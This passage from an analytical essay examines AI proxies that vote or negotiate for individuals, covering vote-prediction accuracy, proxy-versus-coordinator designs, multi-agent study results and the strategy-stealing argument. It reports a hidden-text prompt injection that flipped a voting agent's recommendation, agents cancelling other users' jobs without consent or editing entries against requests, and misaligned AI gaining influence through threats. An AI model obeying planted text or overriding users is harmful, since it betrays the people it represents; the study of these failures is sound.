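Estimated agreement fell little or not at all when the fine-tuned models replaced one person or the whole group, but it fell significantly with models that lacked this training. In one session, a participant supported a wealth tax but repeated an earlier warning that the rich would leave if it were too severe. The larger fine-tuned model's response made the same point, while the smaller one's only agreed with the draft and praised its nuance.

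The measure can fail where representation matters most, when someone holds an unusual view. Jarrett and colleagues observed that the mediator tended to disregard critiques that differed sharply from the rest. If Ruth is the only resident who asks for a disabled bay and the mediator ignores her request, a representative that leaves it out will lead to the same text as she would, and its gap will be zero. Jarrett and colleagues also didn't ask participants whether they endorsed what the models wrote for them. They intend the models for simulations, in which designers could test a procedure cheaply before using it with people, and don't advocate them as substitutes for human accountability.

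### From augmented democracy to AI delegates

The idea of software that votes for each citizen is older than today's language models. In his 2018 TED talk, *A bold idea to replace politicians*, César Hidalgo, director of the Center for Collective Learning, proposed that personal AI representatives should take part in democratic decisions without politicians in between. He pointed out that median turnout over the previous 30 years had been 67% in presidential elections and 42% in elections to the European Parliament. His website, *Augmented Democracy*, defines the idea as using digital twins to help people take part in many decisions.

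The doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) places political proxies between representative and direct democracy. A party offers its policies as a bundle, so a voter who likes its tax policy also has to accept its transport plans. Deciding each policy separately would give her more choice but take far more time than most people have, and a software agent could do the reading for her.

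People are already trying this in *decentralised autonomous organisations* (DAOs), online organisations whose members vote on proposals and whose software carries out the result. Members usually get one vote per token they own. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) notes that participation is often well below 10% of eligible members. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that as few as three to five voters could decide most votes in two large DAOs, Compound and Uniswap. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) suggests that agents could end low turnout by voting on their users' stated preferences, even during the summer holidays, but warns that attackers could manipulate the agents.

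In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed personal agents that would learn from a member's past actions and vote on the member's behalf. Simpler agents were already in use. *Does IOTA plan to explore Agentic Delegators?*, a forum post by the makers of one such agent, says that the agent casts votes automatically before the deadline and lists two DAOs as users. *Exploring AI Potential in DAO Governance*, by another developer, blockful, describes delegates with declared biases, including one that favours funding for public goods. Members choose the delegate they agree with or write their own. A delegate with a published bias is more like a small political party than a personal proxy, and it is easier to check because anyone can compare its votes with its instructions.

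Capponi and colleagues tested a single AI voter on 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs. It chose whichever option should best serve the organisation's long-term growth, and its choices agreed strongly with the actual results. This is useful evidence that a model can understand the proposals, but little evidence that it can represent individuals, since an agent that always agrees with the majority never represents the minority. Higher turnout also wouldn't give members equal influence when votes are weighted by tokens. If Ruth owns ten tokens and an investor owns a million, her proxy can vote on every proposal, but only with the weight of ten tokens.

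Shareholder voting is moving the same way. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes agents that vote according to individual shareholders' preferences. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, a political scientist describes building one with Claude Opus 4.5 and testing it on a deliberately hard case, a proposal that Microsoft report on the human rights risks of its AI systems. The agent recommended voting against it, for the same reasons as its user. The political scientist then added a message to the proposal that the agent could read but people could not see. It claimed that large investors supported the proposal and told the agent to vote in favour, and the agent changed its recommendation. The political scientist found this attack in about ten minutes, although the latest models often detect such tricks.

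Hidden text is the crudest attack, and the political scientist expects campaigns to also test the wording of ballot measures against the major models, as they now test slogans on focus groups. Gudiño-Rosero simulated attacks on AI-assisted deliberation and found that their success depended on the balance of opinion in the group and the style of argument. Owen's attempts to mislead Ruth's agent targeted one agent, but a sentence planted in a ballot measure could reach every voter's proxy at once.

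An agent that resists manipulation and knows Ruth's views still has to decide how to use them. Political theorists call a representative who votes as constituents wish a *delegate*, and one who votes for what they judge to be the constituents' interests a *trustee*. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compares the two approaches by having models vote on behalf of 100 invented Americans. It also records how each model votes without a voter profile, to see which approach produces votes closer to the model's own default. A trustee has more freedom than a delegate, so when Ruth's long-term interests are debatable, a model acting as her trustee can easily fall back on its own opinion. The narrow learner described earlier would act as a delegate and would tell Ruth if it thought she was making a mistake.

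### How accurately models predict a vote

Gudiño-Rosero tested six language models on the choices 267 Brazilians made between pairs of policies from the 2022 programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. After training on half of the participants, the models predicted the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right 76.7% of the time and the next best 70.4%. Gudiño-Rosero compared the models with a rule that assumes left-wing people always choose Lula's policies and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. The rule makes no prediction when both policies come from the same candidate, but the models were right in 65% to 77% of those cases.

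All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and graduates better than people without a degree, even after training on equal numbers from each group. These models are old, and newer ones should do better on average, but the errors remain uneven. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model short profiles of Americans who had voted in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. The profiles covered race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. The models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly, but they got some groups' vote shares wrong by 10 points or more. A 10-point error in a group that makes up 15% of voters moves the total by 1.5 points, enough to turn a 51% win into a 49.5% defeat.

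Querying a model repeatedly didn't help, because it made the same mistake each time, and instructing it to be fair could double a group's error. Removing education from the profiles cut Claude's largest error for any education group by 64%, but removing race raised the average error across racial groups by over 40%. Individual accuracy didn't fall in either case, so a developer tracking only that figure would have missed both changes.

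Politicians may be easier to predict. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) gave models brief descriptions of individual members, and the models' predictions scored about 0.79 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. But those members have public records and usually vote with their political group, while there is no party line to help predict Ruth's opinion of a bicycle lane. Her proxy would know much more about her than the profiles in these studies contain, though the digital-twin studies showed that extra information may help less than expected.

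Like digital twins, vote predictions can get the totals right while getting many individuals wrong. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), a study of Czech elections, adds that this works only if the individual errors are sufficiently uncorrelated. If they lean in one direction, they don't cancel out in the total.

Suppose a share *s* of voters supports the bicycle lane. Proxies misreport a fraction *a* of its supporters as opponents and a fraction *b* of its opponents as supporters. The count will then show:

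reported support = *s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*b*

With true support of 52%, different errors give these results:

| Supporters misreported | Opponents misreported | Votes reported correctly | Reported support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90.0% | 51.6% |
| 40% | 40% | 60.0% | 50.4% |
| 10% | 2% | 93.8% | 47.8% |
| 6% | 2% | 95.9% | 49.8% |

If proxies misreport supporters and opponents at the same rate, and that rate is below 50%, the errors shrink the majority but reverse it only by chance. With a 10% error rate, the lane would lose its majority about one time in 20 in a ballot of 1,000 people, and almost never in a ballot of 100,000. But if proxies misreport 10% of supporters and only 2% of opponents, the lane loses, even though more of the votes are correct. A difference in error rates between the two sides therefore matters more than average accuracy, and a provider that advertises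 "96% accurate" proxies has not shown that they would pick the right winner.

An organisation could look for a skew by asking a random sample of users to vote for themselves and comparing their choices with their proxies', but it would need to count errors in each direction separately. The effect of these errors also depends on the voting method. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) simulated over 50,000 AI voters in 363 elections and budget votes, and found that simple majority voting could be much more vulnerable to inaccurate estimates than methods designed to divide a budget fairly. Under majority rule, a shift of two percentage points can reverse the whole decision.

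### The case against delegated voting

Some objections would apply even to perfectly accurate proxies. People often work out what they think by taking part. If Ruth talks to Malik about the bicycle lane and learns that he has to drive to his early shifts because no buses run at four in the morning, she may change her mind. A proxy that votes on her past opinions gives her no reason to have that conversation. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) similarly argues that AI can make referendums started by citizens cheaper and more frequent, but may also erode the deliberation that gives their results legitimacy.

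Defenders can reply that many people already deliberate very little. California's ballot in November 2024 had ten statewide propositions, and the official guide ran to 128 pages. The political scientist who built the voting agent reports that most voters they know study the top of the ballot, then guess or leave the rest blank. This is a good argument for a proxy that reads the whole guide and asks Ruth about the few choices that depend on her values, but a weaker one for a proxy that votes without her.

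A vote also carries responsibility, because Ruth helps to impose a decision on her neighbours. People already hand much of this responsibility to parties and elected representatives. But a representative usually votes in public, has to answer questions and can lose the next election. Only Ruth can hold her proxy to account, and she may never look at its record.

That record could also undermine the secret ballot, which protects people from bribes and threats because they can't prove how they voted. Ruth's landlord or employer might demand to see her proxy's log as proof. In *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a project called BeTrueCore agrees with Buterin that low turnout and concentrated power are real problems, but would have people cast their own votes, protected by cryptography. Cryptography could also hide a proxy's ballot from outsiders, but it couldn't hide Ruth's choice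 from the proxy.

Delegation to a person is also limited in scale. British law lets voters who can't reach a polling station appoint someone to vote for them, but nobody may vote on behalf of more than four people. One company's model could vote for millions, and a bias too small for any user to notice could decide a close election. According to *Toward Web 4.0*, no DAO limits the share of voting power that AI agents may hold. A limit on each agent would do little to curb a model's influence if thousands of agents ran on it.

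The argument for delegation is strongest for people who would otherwise go unrepresented. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* found that AI representation was more effective for abstainers than for voters in general. But real abstainers cast no ballot, so predictions of their votes can't be checked against one. Atkinson and Saproza excluded non-voters from their samples, as did Qi and colleagues. Some people also abstain on purpose, so a proxy should vote only for those who have asked it to.

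The risks depend on the kind of vote. In a DAO that holds several minor votes a week, Ruth could reasonably let an agent follow her standing instructions, because the votes are public and she can review them. In the bicycle lane vote, her proxy could summarise the plan, ask about her father's parking and suggest how to vote. Ruth could then spend two minutes casting the ballot herself.

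## One agent for each person compared with one agent for everyone

A ballot on the bicycle lane gives Ruth and Malik one vote each, so both know how much they count. When AI agents settle people's affairs, how much each person counts is harder to see, and it depends on whether everyone has a proxy or a single coordinator acts for all of them.

Write uᵢ(*x*) for how good an outcome *x* is for person *i*. The standard coordinator in theoretical work picks the outcome with the highest weighted sum:

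w₁u₁(*x*) + w₂u₂(*x*) + … + wₙuₙ(*x*)

The weight wᵢ is how much person *i* counts. Somebody has to choose it, whether the company that runs the coordinator, a public authority or the users themselves. A proxy for person *i* tries to raise only uᵢ. With proxies, nobody chooses weights, and the outcome is whatever the proxies agree on.

### What bargaining builds in

Suppose a café will pay Ruth and Owen $100 to repair its delivery bicycles together on Saturday. If they can't agree on a split, Ruth can take another job that pays $40, but Owen has no other work. Together they would earn $60 more than they would apart, and two evenly matched proxies would probably divide that gain equally. Ruth would then get $70, which is the $40 she could earn elsewhere plus half the gain, and Owen would get $30. Every extra dollar Ruth could earn elsewhere would raise her share by 50 cents, whether she could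 earn it because of her skill or because of a rich relative.

This bargain implicitly gives Ruth more weight than Owen. Suppose the benefit of money to each person grows with its square root, so the first $10 matters more than the last. A coordinator that weighted the two equally would pay them $50 each. It would choose $70 for Ruth and $30 for Owen only if it gave her benefit about 1.5 times as much weight as his. The proxies reach that split without anyone having decided that she should count for more.

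But a coordinator can't ignore these fallbacks if people are free to leave. If Ruth's other job paid $60, she would turn down $50 and take that job instead. The coordinator therefore has to offer each person at least what they could get without it, which preserves some of the existing advantages. If people couldn't leave, the coordinator could use any weights, so it would matter a great deal who ran it.

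Giving everyone's preferences equal weight also requires a common scale for how strong those preferences are, which people's choices alone can't supply. Developers could score each person's worst option as 0 and best as 1, but then a person who slightly prefers one appointment time would count as much as a person who urgently needs it.

Asking people how strongly they feel invites exaggeration. In Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the assistance game, cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monsters". These are imaginary beings who feel joy and misery so intensely that a coordinator adding up happiness would give them nearly everything. Russell points out that people could pretend to be utility monsters to get a larger share.

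### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

The best-known reason for a coordinator to add up weighted utilities, despite the trouble over the weights, is a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a geometric argument for the theorem and an example in which a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values no cake at 0, half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30.

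We can plot each option as a point, with Alice's value first and Bob's second. The points are (30, 0) if she gets the cake, (20, 20) if they share it and (0, 30) if he gets it. The robot can also choose between options at random, which fills in all the points between them, so the possible results form a solid shape with no dents. A sensible robot picks a point on the outer edge, where neither person can do better unless the other does worse. Economists call such a choice *Pareto-optimal*.

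Because the shape has no dents, you can lay a ruler against any point on that edge with the whole shape on one side. The ruler's slope gives a pair of weights under which no other point has a higher weighted sum than the point it touches. So if a coordinator's policy doesn't maximise any weighted sum, some other policy would be better for one of its users and no worse for the others.

That is a strong argument for the form of the rule, but it puts almost no limit on the weights. If the weights add up to 1, the robot gives Alice the whole cake when her weight is above 2/3, splits it between her and Bob when her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Bob the whole cake when her weight is below 1/3. All three results are Pareto-optimal. Harsanyi separately argued for equal weights, reasoning that an impartial person would choose as if she were equally likely to be anyone. But that argument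 also requires a common scale for comparing different people's gains.

### When users disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about what will happen. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) derives the result that replaces it when people's beliefs differ.

Suppose Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. Getting the whole cake is worth 30 to each of them, and sharing it is worth 20. Both would welcome a rule that gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green, because each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the rule. A robot with fixed weights can't follow this rule, since no single pair of weights makes it best to give everything to Alice in one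 case and everything to Bob in the other.

The robot needs weights that change with what it observes:

new weight of person *i* ∝ starting weight × probability that person *i* gave to the observations

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's 0.1. Alice gets the cake because her weight is now above 2/3. Desai and colleagues proved that a policy is Pareto-optimal only if its weights shift this way, towards whoever predicts better. They compare this shift to settling a bet. When everybody has the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the policy maximizes Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

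Desai and colleagues also built a small robot of this kind and put it on a simulated frozen lake. One user wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed its steps always worked. The other wanted goal 2 and believed one step in five would slip. On a lake with no slipping, the robot first set off for goal 2, but after eight good steps in a row it turned round and went to goal 1. The second user had given those eight steps a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the first user's weight had grown by a factor of about six relative to the second's. On a slippery lake, the first slip cut the first user's weight to zero.

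Both users agree to such a system at the start because each expects to win. On the lake without slipping, the second user would have thought her prospects were good until the robot turned, and very poor after that. Desai and colleagues note that a losing user may be tempted to stop cooperating.

Small differences in belief can also grow into large differences in influence. Suppose Ruth puts the chance of rain at 60% each day, Malik puts it at 40%, and it rains on seven days out of ten. A coordinator that began by weighting them equally would now give Ruth about five times as much weight as Malik, even in decisions that have nothing to do with the weather. Influence would steadily shift to people with better information, much as money does in a market. The theorem is correct, but few people would want their influence over a public service to depend on how well they forecast.

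### The loyal robot and the impartial one

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell asks whether anyone would want an assistant that weighs everybody equally. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the main passages in *Russell's Human Compatible*, his review on Overcoming Bias. In Russell's example, Harriet owns a robot called Robbie. If Robbie is loyal only to her and she doesn't care about other people, it may steal from bank accounts on her behalf. Making Harriet liable for the damage would teach Robbie to avoid detection. Even if the law stopped the crimes, Robbie would jump queues and exploit every legal loophole, which would be intolerable once millions of robots did it.

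A robot that gives everyone's interests equal weight may neglect its owner. In Russell's *Science Focus* article, Harriet comes home after a day without lunch and asks her robot, Robbie, for dinner. Robbie tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Nobody would pay for such a robot, so Russell suggests that Robbie should give Harriet's interests some extra weight, perhaps in line with what she paid.

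Suppose Ruth's robot gives her extra weight by counting a stranger's minute as a tenth of hers. If pushing into a queue saves her five minutes and delays ten people by one minute each, pushing in is worth 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 4 minutes, so the robot does it. It would wait only if it counted a stranger's minute as at least half of hers. Hanson objects to Russell's compromise because any extra weight on Harriet similarly leaves some theft worthwhile. A commenter on the review replied that a robot could treat harming people differently from failing to help them. That seems right. Ruth's proxy can work for her alone and still refuse to lie about the brakes, as most people would expect of a lawyer or an estate agent.

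Hanson's other objection is that Russell imagines a world where only Harriet has an advanced robot. He argues that if nearly everyone had one, the others would watch for cheating and work together to discourage it. This is plausible for queue-jumping, which the victims can see. It is less convincing for a harm that costs each of a million people one cent, or for Anthropic's market experiment, where the other agents matched prices too.

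A coordinator that counts all its users equally is an impartial Robbie on a smaller scale. Ruth's request may have to wait because someone else's is more urgent. She would probably accept that from a clinic, but not from an agent negotiating her salary.

### Two ways for a group to fail

Even if every proxy is as loyal as its owner could wish, the owners can all end up worse off than they need to be. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, analyse this with a model in which each person hands all their decisions to one agent. In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a coast road. The motorway is worth 6 to a passenger and the coast road 2, but if both cars take the same road, congestion costs each of them 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coast. The table gives the first passenger's result and then the second's:

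| | Second car takes the motorway | Second car takes the coast road |
|---|---|---|
| First car takes the motorway | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| First car takes the coast road | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car serves its own passenger best by taking the motorway, whatever the other car does. Both cars therefore take it, and the passengers get a total of 6. A coordinator would send one car down each road, for a total of 8, and could swap the cars' roads each day so that each passenger averaged 4.

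Sourbut and colleagues call this a failure of *cooperation*. A failure of *control* occurs when an agent doesn't do what its own principal wants, such as when a car takes the motorway although its passenger would rather see the sea. Control can fail because the agent has the wrong goal or pursues the right one badly, and cooperation can fail because a group's goals conflict or because the group is poor at working around the conflict.

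Perfect control has been proved to guarantee very little. In some games with two players and two actions, both agents are perfectly loyal and rational, yet the only stable outcome loses almost everything the group could have had. In games with more actions, this can happen even when the agents' goals are nearly identical. Perfect cooperation between perfectly loyal agents does guarantee a Pareto-optimal result, but not the highest total for the principals, because the agents may in effect count one person's gains more heavily than another's, as with Ruth's hidden advantage over Owen.

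In Sourbut and colleagues' simulations of small random games, the principals did better as each of the four measures improved, and goals mattered more than competence. In practice, each failure needs its own repair. For example, teaching Ruth's car more about her tastes won't clear the motorway, but giving the cars a way to make and keep agreements might.

Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that a group of agents may lack properties that its members have, such as corrigibility. For example, Ruth can switch off her own proxy, but that may not stop a plan that fifty proxies are carrying out together.

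### *Worse Together*

These games don't show how much today's agents lose by working separately. In *Worse Together* (October 2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen compared a coordinator with teams in which each user had their own agent. Only some of the teams could send messages. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings, usually 20 times each, and said they would release 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench. Depending on the setting, they used up to five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max.

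In every setting the users wanted different things from one limited resource:

- *A computing budget.* Between 4 and 16 researchers each ask an agent to run a set of jobs overnight. In one scenario the jobs need 288 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) and the budget is 100 million. The score is the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible.
- *A merge queue.* Four programmers each want a repair added to shared software before a deadline, but there isn't enough testing time for all four. The score is again a share of the best possible value.
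- *A clinic.* Urgent patients ring a fully booked clinic. To succeed, an agent must book the patient in time by moving a routine appointment, and the routine patient must get a new one. Each team has 17 to 52 agents.
- *Personal assistants.* Groups of 4 to 16 people share a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip, and one of them makes a particular request. The score is how often the final order or booking respects it.

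The table shows the results for the two Claude models in the first three settings:

| Setting | Coordinator, Opus 5 | Team with messages, Opus 5 | Coordinator, Sonnet 5 | Team with messages, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, all facts in one call | 83.3% | 71.1% | 88.7% | 85.2% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 84.6% | 70.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |

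In the personal-assistant setting, the coordinator respected the request about twice as often as teams with messages. Silent teams rarely respected it, and on the computing budget they reached only 7% and 2% of the best possible value. In the clinic, however, Opus 5's silent teams scored higher than the teams that could send messages (81.0% to 69.5% on the scenarios both ran). Silent agents in the clinic could still read shared patient notes, which may have given them enough information without the distraction of messages.

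### Why the teams did worse

Many agents did nothing on the computing budget. In teams of 4, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol's took at least one action, but in teams of 16 only 10% and 25% did. Larger teams also used more of the budget on jobs that never finished. No agent was responsible for deciding which work mattered most.

GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A high group score is therefore a poor guide to whether people would accept the arrangement, because it doesn't help the researcher whose job was cancelled.

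Teams in the merge queue put the more valuable repair first in only 19% to 49% of the pairs of repairs they merged, compared with 97% to 100% for the coordinator.

The clinic scenarios often depended on a fact that one person knew about another. In one, Dennis Ashfold takes the blood thinner warfarin and rings only to ask the date of his next test. A relative ringing about her own inhaler mentions that the emergency dentist has just given Dennis metronidazole, which can make warfarin dangerously strong, so someone has to connect the two calls. When Opus 5's teams failed patients whose facts were scattered, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases, but nobody booked the patient in time. Opus 5 tended to offer a later day. Sonnet 5 more often suggested a waiting list, self-care or the emergency department, and a single agent had all the facts at some point in fewer than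 half of its failures.

In the personal-assistant setting, the main problem was timing. In one example, Darius, who has coeliac disease, is sharing a team dinner with a $92 budget. His notes ask the team not to spend its budget on expensive gluten-free dishes for him, because two plain side dishes are enough. An order that respects this request costs $91.90. In settings like this one, the agent placing the order was nearly always sent the request, but it received the message before paying in only 47% to 67% of cases. When the message arrived too late, the order respected the request 19% to 36% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% otherwise.

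Agents also changed one another's entries. At least one edit went against the user's request in 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model. In over half of the runs with Claude models, an agent made a claim about somebody without evidence. Paliskara and colleagues didn't establish that these faults caused the low scores. They used a Claude model to identify the unsupported claims and didn't check its judgements against human judgements.

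Part of the gap comes from dividing work between any two current agents, rather than from representing different people. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports on a study called CooperBench in which two coding agents that shared a task did worse than one agent alone, even though they weren't serving rival users.

### What fixed the teams

No single remedy worked in every setting. On the computing budget task, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Users kept their own agents, and the lead either controlled all the jobs or only gave advice. Both versions beat the leaderless team at every team size. When they also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

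That comparison isn't quite fair to the coordinator. The researchers told the lead to put the budget where it did the most good and not to aim for equal shares, and in the strict version they added that giving a user nothing was a normal outcome. The coordinator's users asked it only to do its best for everyone. Since the score was total value, the researchers had in effect told the lead which weights would score well.

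A lead without such guidance could do harm. In the hardest merge-queue scenario, the coordinator reached 79% of the best plan with either model:

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Team with messages | 65% | 55% |
| The same team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Lead, shared priority order, and the lowest repair dropped at the start | 95% | 96% |

Opus 5's agents reached 97% without a lead once they knew the release manager's priority order. The agreed order seems to have mattered more than having a lead, though the researchers ran the successful versions only about five times per scenario.

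In the clinic, instructions were enough for the teams of agents to outscore the coordinator. The best set of instructions told every agent not to send an urgent patient elsewhere, to act on facts it heard from another caller, and to book before ending the call. With these instructions, Opus 5's teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3% over all 24 scenarios, compared with 84.3% for its coordinator. Sonnet 5's teams rose from 65.3% to 91.8%, compared with 74.2% for its coordinator. The coordinator didn't receive these instructions and might also have improved with them.

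The best fix for the shared orders was a platform change that stopped an agent from paying while it had unread messages. When Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed runs with only this change, the new runs respected the request 73.1% of the time with Opus 5 and 62.3% with Sonnet 5. Repeating the runs without the change gave 45.5% and 30.3%, and letting only a lead pay gave almost the same figures.

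### How much this favours a coordinator

*Worse Together* is good evidence that current agents coordinate badly when developers simply give each user one and let the agents exchange messages. It is weaker evidence that a coordinator is the better design, because the coordinator started with the large advantage of receiving every request in one place. In the clinic, GPT-5.6-sol's team trailed its coordinator by 36 points when the facts were scattered, but by only 4 when each patient gave all the facts in one call. Opus 5's team still trailed by about 12 points when patients gave the facts in one call, so scattered information doesn't explain the whole gap.

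The choice of scenarios may also have helped the coordinator. During development, Paliskara and colleagues screened the clinic scenarios so that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed about 80% of the time. This was a sensible way to ensure that failures came from poor coordination rather than task difficulty, but it selected scenarios that suit a coordinator. The gap may not be the same size in clinics in general.

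The researchers also assigned a value to every job and repair in advance, so the hardest question, whose work should come first, had a correct answer. Real researchers who share a budget would argue about those values, and a coordinator would have to take somebody's side.

Above all, the users were simulated and had no reason to distrust the coordinator or lie to it. Suppose Ruth and Owen tell a coordinator their limits for the bicycle, and it sets the price halfway between them. Ruth would accept as little as $220 and Owen would pay up to $280, so if both are honest, the price is $250. If Ruth claims that her minimum is $240, the price rises to $260. Owen can lower the price in the same way by understating his maximum. But if she claims $255 and he claims $245, the coordinator finds no price that suits both, and they lose a sale that would have left them $60 better off in total.

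A cleverer pricing rule can't fully solve this. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each have a private price limit, and neither can be sure that a sale is worthwhile, no voluntary scheme without an outside subsidy can bring about every worthwhile sale. The result applies equally to proxies and coordinators, but it means that people with opposed interests still bargain when they use a coordinator, through what they tell it.

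People also have to trust a coordinator with private information. The coordinator for the team dinner could read everyone's health notes. Colleagues ordering food might not mind, but Ruth would be unwise to tell her landlord's coordinator the highest rent she could pay.

The evidence therefore favours a coordinator where people share a resource, roughly agree on what matters and gain little by lying, as patients at a clinic mostly do. It applies much less to sales, wages and rents, where the loyalty of a separate proxy is worth more, even if some efficiency is lost.

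### Mixed designs

Most of the successful repairs in *Worse Together* fell between a pure team and a pure coordinator. Each user kept an agent, and the agents shared a lead, a priority order or a rule that the platform enforced. An advisory lead is the mildest change, because each user's agent can still act on its own. A lead with sole control over the jobs is close to a coordinator, except that each user still has an agent to argue their case.

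The protocol that Qian and colleagues designed for agents with different owners relies on common rules instead of a lead. In its stricter mode, an agent must propose a change and wait for the shared program to authorise it. The program rejects changes based on an outdated version of the shared work. If the agents can't settle a dispute in time, it freezes the disputed part until someone with authority decides. In Darius's case, an agent would have had to propose the order before paying, which would have given his own agent a chance to object. This takes time, and a team with 21 minutes to order dinner can't wait long for an arbiter.

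Proxies and a coordinator can also divide the work by stage. Desai and colleagues describe people who bargain over a shared machine's priorities before it begins to act. Once a year, the residents' proxies in Ruth's building could negotiate rules for the roof terrace, such as how many parties each flat may hold and how much notice Malik gets before an early shift. A coordinator would then run the calendar by those rules, and Ruth's proxy would check that it had followed them. Residents would not have to bargain every weekend, and they would need to tell the coordinator only about their bookings, not what a party is worth to them.

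Bargaining over the rules would still favour residents with good alternatives, so it might be better to settle them by an equal vote. Nobody appears to have tested such an arrangement with real users. It would also need an owner with the authority to set it up. Paliskara and colleagues caution that shared workspaces often develop without one, so the agents may have no lead or common rules when they first meet.

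## Who controls the proxies and whether they protect their users' influence

Ruth's proxy could win her a good price for everything she sells and still leave her with less say over her future. Influence is relative, so her share shrinks if companies, governments or badly aligned AI systems gain influence faster than she does, even if her own agent improves. She also depends on the company that owns the model behind her agent, because it can change the agent's behaviour overnight.

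### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano gave a reason for optimism in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagines a world where people control 99% of all resources and a misaligned AI system controls the other 1%. The argument, which Christiano credits to Jessica Taylor, has four steps:

1. Divide the people into 99 groups, so that each group has as many resources as the misaligned AI.
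2. Give each group an aligned AI that is just as capable. Whatever plan the misaligned AI uses to gain influence, each group can then follow a comparable plan.
3. All 100 players are now in the same position, so each should expect the same share of influence over the future, which is 1%.
4. People as a whole therefore keep about 99%.

The name comes from a proof about games like noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

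People can keep their own goals and only need to match the misaligned AI's ability to gain what Christiano calls *flexible influence*, such as money, knowledge and allies, which they can later use for whatever they want. Getting rich first would help both an AI that wants to cover the world in factories and a family that wants a garden.

Wei Dai pointed out that people use the name for two claims. One is that people can keep their share of influence, and the other is that keeping it would lead to a good future. The first could be true and the second false, because people could keep 99% of the world's resources and waste them.

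### Where copying fails

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, and several of them apply directly to personal proxies.

An opponent can defeat Ruth's proxy by changing Ruth's mind, because the proxy is gathering influence for a person who will decide later how to use it. A misaligned AI already has its final goal and may not respond to argument, so the proxy can't count on persuading it in return. The proxy could screen what Ruth reads, but then it would control which arguments reach her. Some values are also easier to argue for than others, which gives an advantage to whoever holds them.

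Threats are also hard to copy. Suppose the misaligned AI can credibly threaten to destroy 30% of what everybody else owns. People would lose almost 30% of the world's resources if it carried out the threat, so they might hand over 10% to prevent it. The AI's share would then rise from 1% to 11%. An aligned AI could make the same threat only if it was willing to destroy things its users care about. The four-step argument doesn't account for threats because it assumes that the total amount of influence is fixed, and carrying out a threat would shrink that total. People could refuse ever to give in, which would remove the reason for threatening them, but they would suffer badly if the AI didn't believe them and carried out its threat.

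The 99 groups also have to coordinate. A misaligned AI with one simple goal can make a thousand copies of itself that share that goal, but a thousand proxies each represent a different person, which makes coordination harder. The teams in *Worse Together* struggled even to order dinner for people who were on good terms.

Finally, people care about things other than long-run influence. Ruth spends money on visiting her father, and the misaligned AI has no father to visit. If the AI invests everything in the long run and people invest only part of what they have, its share grows:

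| Part of their resources that people invest in the long run | Misaligned AI's share of long-run influence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |

Christiano considers this a one-time advantage for the AI that doesn't change the basic argument. Wei Dai objected that people could lose much of what they value even from a one-time loss, if on reflection they would wish they had cared more about the distant future. Christiano replied that he does worry about people neglecting the future, and about people giving their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

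But visiting her father isn't a mistake that Ruth's proxy should correct. A proxy that cut her spending to protect her influence in 2090 would be ignoring what she wants now. Some of the loss in the table comes from people spending money on the lives they want.

### Whether a deferential agent falls behind

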